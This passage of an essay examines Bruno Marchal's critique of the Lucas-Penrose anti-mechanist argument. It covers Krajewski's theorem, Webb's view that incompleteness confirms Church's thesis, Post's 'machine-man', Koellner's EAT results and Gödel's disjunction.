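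Marchal's C satisfies both principles without contradiction because C is not a predicate of the machine's language. Penrose's argument cannot use C for the same reason. Stern reconstructs "I am F" as the statement that for every sentence x, F proves x if and only if x is in K, and this requires K to be a predicate, as B is. Penrose in effect wants a notion that has truth built in, like C, but that can also be used in general statements within the system, like B. Marchal does not say this in the 2013 message, but it makes his diagnosis more convincing for Penrose's argument than for Lucas's. Stern also builds a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, so the question is not entirely settled, but he finds the resulting argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

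### Self-trust and Marchal's dilemma

An anti-mechanist can answer that none of this addresses how people actually trust themselves. Lucas never claimed to have a formal proof of his own consistency, and in *Satan stultified* (Lucas 2003), his rejoinder to Benacerraf, he accepts that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. Weinberg made a similar point to Marchal, arguing that we cannot doubt our own consistency without also doubting the consistency of our doubt. Marchal replied that neither we nor machines can help doubting our consistency, but that we cannot doubt our consciousness here and now.

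Marchal's general answer is a dilemma. If the anti-mechanist presents the argument "in an effective way", a machine can refute it precisely, and if the argument relies on some fuzziness, it proves nothing. He recommends Judson Webb's *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics* (1980), which contains much the same dilemma. In Webb's version, a machine can simulate the anti-mechanist's constructions as soon as they are effective enough to be sure of.

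Krajewski proves a theorem that supports the claim about precise arguments. Suppose an anti-mechanist has a mechanical method which, for every consistent machine, produces a sentence of arithmetic that the machine does not prove. The sentence need not be a Gödel sentence, or even true. Let A be the set of all the sentences the method produces. Since the method is mechanical, some machine M produces exactly A. If A were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, and the method would have to produce a sentence outside A for M. But everything the method produces is in A. So A is inconsistent, and anyone who follows the method will eventually be committed to a contradiction. A parallel theorem shows that Penrose, who needs to respond only to sound machines, would include a falsehood among his responses.

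Lucas can object that he responds only to machines a mechanist vouches for as consistent. Krajewski replies that no mechanical procedure lists all and only the consistent machines, so a mechanist who could always vouch correctly would have more than mechanical powers. Lucas also distinguishes the precise argument from a looser style of arguing, which an intelligent mind can apply to new cases even though nobody has fully specified it. Krajewski answers that if this style is not mechanical, Lucas has assumed what he set out to prove.

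Marchal goes too far when he says that a vague argument proves nothing, if this means that it gives no reason for belief. People have good informal grounds for believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Benacerraf gives a better reply by imagining a machine called Maud, who can prove that if she is consistent, her Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorems do not prevent her from becoming informally convinced that it is true, as long as she does not count this conviction as a proof. If human self-trust is something less than proof, a machine can have it too. Lucas compares what people trust with what machines prove, and his comparison is no longer persuasive when the same standard is applied to both.

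Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, is harsher about the vagueness. He identifies several theses attributed to Lucas and Penrose, and judges their concepts so vague that every thesis is either practically meaningless or obviously false. This agrees with Marchal's complaint, but a critic could make the same complaint about Marchal's claim that we cannot "know" which machine we are.

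Marchal is in the majority in rejecting the argument. He said in his 2004 talk that, as far as he knew, no logician had ever been convinced by it, and Krajewski reports more cautiously that most mathematical logicians think it is wrong. Krajewski, following John Burgess, divides these logicians into two groups. Some say that we may be consistent machines without being able to know it, and others that we may be inconsistent machines. Marchal takes the first view, since he interviews only correct machines. Benacerraf and Webb had already published most of his case, and his own contribution is to state the error as a confusion between two formulas of provability logic. A logician can reject the argument without being a mechanist, as Gödel's example shows. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but thought that his theorems alone could not show it.

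## Whether incompleteness supports mechanism

Marchal argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't refute mechanism, as Lucas and Penrose think, and he also claims that they help it. The second claim is stronger, because theorems that don't refute mechanism might have no bearing on it. In the 2004 talk, Marchal distinguishes people who think incompleteness shows that we are not machines, people who doubt that it matters either way, and people who think it is "really a chance for mechanism" (in French, *chance* means luck). He places himself in the last group, with the philosopher Judson Webb. Yet he opens the same talk by saying that he will argue neither for nor against mechanism.

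Marchal says that he belongs to the group "quasi by construction", presumably because his three-part definition of mechanism includes Church's thesis. Anything that supports the thesis then supports part of the definition, but the claim about minds is in a different part, the "yes doctor" hypothesis.

### From Church's thesis to incompleteness

Webb's argument starts from a derivation that Marchal works through in the talk. A function on the natural numbers is total if it has a value for every number. Imagine a programming language, T-Fortran, whose grammar guarantees that every program computes a total function, and which has a program for every total function that anyone can compute. We can list its programs in alphabetical order as P1, P2, P3 and so on, and define

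g(n) = Pn(n) + 1.

To compute g(n), we find the nth program, run it on n and add one to the result. The program always gives an answer, so g is total and computable, and T-Fortran must have a program for it, say Pk. But then Pk(k) = Pk(k) + 1, which is impossible, so no such language exists.

This argument does not apply to the real language FORTRAN, because FORTRAN programs need not stop. We can list them too, and we can write a FORTRAN program Pk for the corresponding g. But to find g(k), the computer must first run Pk on k, which means finding g(k), so it runs forever. The equation g(k) = g(k) + 1 is then not a contradiction, since neither side has a value. Logicians call a function like g partial, meaning that it may lack a value for some numbers.

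According to Church's thesis, FORTRAN can compute every computable function, total or partial. But no mechanical test can pick out the programs that compute total functions, because with such a test we could delete all the others and get T-Fortran back.

Incompleteness follows from this. Take any sound theory that can express "this program computes a total function", and list the programs for which it proves this. Because the theory is sound, every program on the list does compute a total function, so the function g for this list is also total and computable. If the theory proved that some program for g computes a total function, that program would be on the list and the contradiction would return. So the theory does not prove that any program for g computes a total function, although this is true of every such program. *Reflections on Church's thesis* (1987), an article on Webb's book, reports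 that Stephen Kleene began to prove incompleteness from the thesis as soon as the thesis became public.

Webb sees incompleteness as a consequence of the thesis. Because Gödel proved it in 1931 without using the thesis, Webb counts the result as confirmation. If Gödel's system had turned out to be complete, that would have counted against the thesis.

This is weak confirmation. If people had some definite method, unknown to us and beyond any Turing machine, for telling whether a program will stop, Church's thesis would be false, but Gödel's theorem about formal systems would still be true. The theorem therefore does not favour the thesis over this possibility. The theorem does explain why diagonal arguments fail to refute the thesis. To construct by diagonalization a computable function that no FORTRAN program computes, one would need a complete list of the programs for total functions, and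 there is no mechanical way to get one.

Even if the Church-Turing thesis were strongly confirmed, we would learn little about minds, because it covers only what a person can do by following a definite procedure. It leaves open whether everything a person does comes down to following one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. Marchal notes that Gödel came to accept it after reading Turing. Gödel still remained convinced that the mind is not a machine. Opponents of mechanism also use the thesis when they extend their argument from Turing machines to every possible machine.

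### Post's machine-man

The American logician Emil Post found both incompleteness and the argument against mechanism about ten years before Gödel published. *Emil Post* (Urquhart 2008) reconstructs the work, which Post did at Princeton in 1920–21. Post studied "normal systems", which start from one string of letters and use rules that each remove a given string from the front and add another at the end. He showed how to reduce much more complicated systems to this form, and he came to believe that normal systems can generate any set of strings that a finite process can. Under plausible assumptions, this claim is equivalent to Church's thesis.

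A diagonal argument seemed to refute Post's thesis. We can list the normal systems that generate strings of the single letter *a* and define a set D that contains the string of n *a*'s exactly when the nth system does not generate it. No system on the list generates D. Post kept his thesis and concluded that no finite process generates D either, and hence that no procedure can decide in every case what a normal system generates. Any formal system that proves only true statements about what normal systems generate must therefore leave some true ones unproved. He inferred that logic is "essentially creative", because once someone has made a machine, we can prove a theorem that it does not prove.

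This is Lucas's argument, but Post retracted it. Marchal quotes him: "The conclusion that man is not a machine is invalid." Post thought we can say only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can. To illustrate this, he observed that one could construct a "machine-man" who would prove a similar theorem about his own mental acts.

The evidence for Post's priority is his own later account, in a 1941 manuscript that a journal rejected and that did not appear until 1965. According to a biographical article in Inference (2018), the manuscript's appendix draws on his notes and diary from 1920 to 1922.

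Marchal thinks Post's revised conclusion is still too strong, because a machine can construct a copy of itself. Suppose a machine D, given the description of any machine M, produces M applied to M's description. Given its own description, D produces D applied to D's description, which is the arrangement we started with. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this trick and lets any kind of program use its own text. So Post should have said only that man cannot both construct a machine that does his thinking and prove that it does.

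This amendment, like the claim that we cannot know which machine we are, needs the further condition that the builder can prove his own consistency. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but it can describe a copy of its own program and prove that the copy has the same theorems, since the two programs are identical.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a formal system, EAT, that includes this condition. It combines arithmetic, a theory of truth and an operator K for what an idealised human mind can prove. Its axioms imply that the mind proves only truths and knows this about itself. Three results, two by William Reinhardt and one by Timothy Carlson, settle which forms of mechanism EAT allows:

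| Claim about the idealised mind's mathematics | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind proves | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to do so | No (Reinhardt) |

The last row is Marchal's amendment with the missing condition added. The middle row goes further than Post did, since it allows a mind to know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which machine it is. None of this supports mechanism, however, because a mind that could prove every truth of arithmetic would also satisfy the axioms of EAT, and no machine can prove every such truth.

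Post's machine-man is limited as evidence in the same way. If another machine can also find a truth that a given machine misses, our ability to find it is not evidence for or against our being machines.

Post connected his thesis with the mind more closely than Church did. De Mol (2013), in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, describes how Post objected to Church's treating the thesis as a definition. Post considered it a hypothesis about the "mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" that continual testing might turn into a natural law. If Post was right, Webb's confirmation implies that there are problems people cannot solve by any finite method. But people can share a limit with machines without being machines, and De Mol warns that Post's view does not imply that he thought the mind is like a Turing machine.

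### An "exact law of psychology"

Marchal's third ground is the ability of machines to analyse themselves. He takes up a remark by the logician Torkel Franzén, who wrote a book about misuses of Gödel's theorems. Franzén describes how much Peano arithmetic can prove about itself. He then concludes, "in the spirit of" the metaphorical applications he criticises, that if the human mind has anything like this power of self-analysis, we can expect to understand ourselves perfectly. The remark reads as a parody, since people more often cite Gödel to argue that the mind cannot understand itself.

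Marchal replies that applying Gödel's theorems to people need not be metaphorical. If mechanism is true, there is a level at which a description of me is a description of a machine, and Gödel's theorems apply to that machine. The second theorem then becomes what he calls an "exact law of psychology". A consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency by reasoning about a description of itself at a correct substitution level. Marchal finds it remarkable that a rich enough machine can prove this law. A Löbian machine, for example, proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its consistency.

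But Marchal infers the law from mechanism, and he says that the substitution level "exists by assumption". For the law to support mechanism, we would have to find that people obey it and that they would be less likely to obey it if they were not machines.

The second condition fails for at least some alternatives to machines. In a note to the 2004 talk, Marchal mentions that Solovay's methods also cover notions of belief that no machine could have. In one example, Bp means that p holds in every transitive model of set theory (roughly, every model in which membership has its real meaning). All truths of arithmetic hold in these models, so no machine can list all of such a believer's beliefs. The believer still obeys the laws of G, including Löb's formula and the second incompleteness theorem. If people obeyed these laws too, they might be believers of this sort rather than machines.

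It is also unclear what it would mean for people to obey the law. The law concerns a consistent prover that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Koellner points out that most logical truths are too long for any actual person to comprehend, and he discusses only an idealised mind. Someone who declares "I am consistent" has not necessarily broken the law, because the declaration may not be a proof and the person may not be consistent. To test the law, psychologists would first have to specify which of a person's assertions count as proved.

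Marchal's idealisation requires less than full soundness. He says he can excuse a machine that believes London is the capital of France, since it may just be bad at geography. He does require the machine to be right about its own beliefs and consistency, though people are often wrong about those too.

A mechanist need not suppose that the brain runs a program for proving theorems. In *Penrose and algorithms*, Peck (2007) asked members of the everything-list what they thought of Penrose. The question prompted Marchal's message of that year, and another member replied with a passage from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compares mathematics with chess. Even if no practical algorithm guarantees checkmate, a superb player may still be running an algorithm. Similarly, the brain could be running an algorithm for staying alive that, as a by-product, is very good but not infallible at recognising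 mathematical truths.

Dennett's argument defends mechanism about actual people better than Marchal's does, because it does not require them to be sound. But it also weakens Marchal's positive case. If Dennett is right, a correct description of me describes a survival program, and nothing guarantees that the program's mathematical assertions form a consistent set to which the second incompleteness theorem applies.

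LauLuna, a later contributor to the same discussion, took the opposite view from Marchal. He found Penrose's argument inconclusive, but thought one had to grant that it makes it seem less likely that machines can reproduce human reason. Like Penrose, he reasoned that people could inspect the algorithm behind their mathematics and ought to find it correct. But Dennett's algorithm is not correct in every case, so a careful inspector should not certify it as correct.

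### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. In his 1951 lecture he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. Both alternatives may be true.

Koellner sets out the argument by supposing that some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind proves. The mind proves only truths, so the machine is sound, and by the first theorem there is a truth of arithmetic that it does not prove. The mind therefore proves neither this truth nor its negation, which is false, so the problem is absolutely unsolvable. Reinhardt proved a formal version of the disjunction in EAT. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) also notes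 that precise versions are provable, and agrees with Krajewski that incompleteness alone does not refute mechanism.

Given the disjunction, mechanists have to accept that if the idealised mind is a machine, there are arithmetical truths it can never prove. Gödel was convinced that there are no such truths, though he admitted that he could not prove this. Anyone who shares his conviction has a reason to reject mechanism. Marchal has to deny Gödel's claim, at least for the idealised mind, and provability logic does not show that he is right to do so.

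Gödel also thought that absolutely unsolvable problems would support realism about mathematics, reasoning that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. This would suit Marchal, whose definition of mechanism already includes arithmetical realism. But Gödel's premise is doubtful, since people invented chess and do not know whether White can always force a win.

Craig Weinberg quoted Gödel's disjunction against Marchal on the everything-list in December 2013. He took Gödel to mean that mathematics cannot contain the reality of human experience. Marchal agreed that mathematics, and even arithmetic, is incompletable, but he answered the part about experience with a question mark. He wrote that Gödel showed only that no machine or effective sound theory can enumerate arithmetical truth. Marchal is right about the theorem. He could also have pointed out that Weinberg had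 ignored the second alternative, and that Gödel was speaking of the mind's power to prove theorems. Weinberg acknowledged that the word "experience" was his own, not Gödel's.

### Marchal's further conclusions

Marchal uses mechanism to reach much larger conclusions, and each needs premises that incompleteness does not supply. He first argues that mechanism makes a person's future uncertain even when every physical event is determined. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys a traveller, and other machines rebuild him in both Washington and Moscow. Each copy finds himself in one city, so the traveller could not have predicted which city he would see. This argument needs the "yes doctor" hypothesis and the assumption that he survives in both places, but not incompleteness. To derive physics from arithmetic, Marchal adds a program that runs every possible program a little at a time and so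 passes through every state that any of us could be in. He must then assume either that the universe is large enough to run this program forever, or that conscious experience does not depend on physical activity and that computations exist in arithmetic without anything to run them. He uses provability logic only after this, when he represents certainty about a physical outcome by the formula Bp ∧ ¬B¬p, restricts p to Σ1 sentences and compares the resulting logic with quantum logic. The comparison could in principle count for or against mechanism, but in 2004 he did not yet know whether the results favoured it. Finally, to attribute consciousness to universal machines, he needs a premise that connects logic to experience, such as that Bp ∧ p describes a subject who is aware of something. In 2013 he suggested that consciousness might be consistency as seen from the first person, and called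 this only an approximation.
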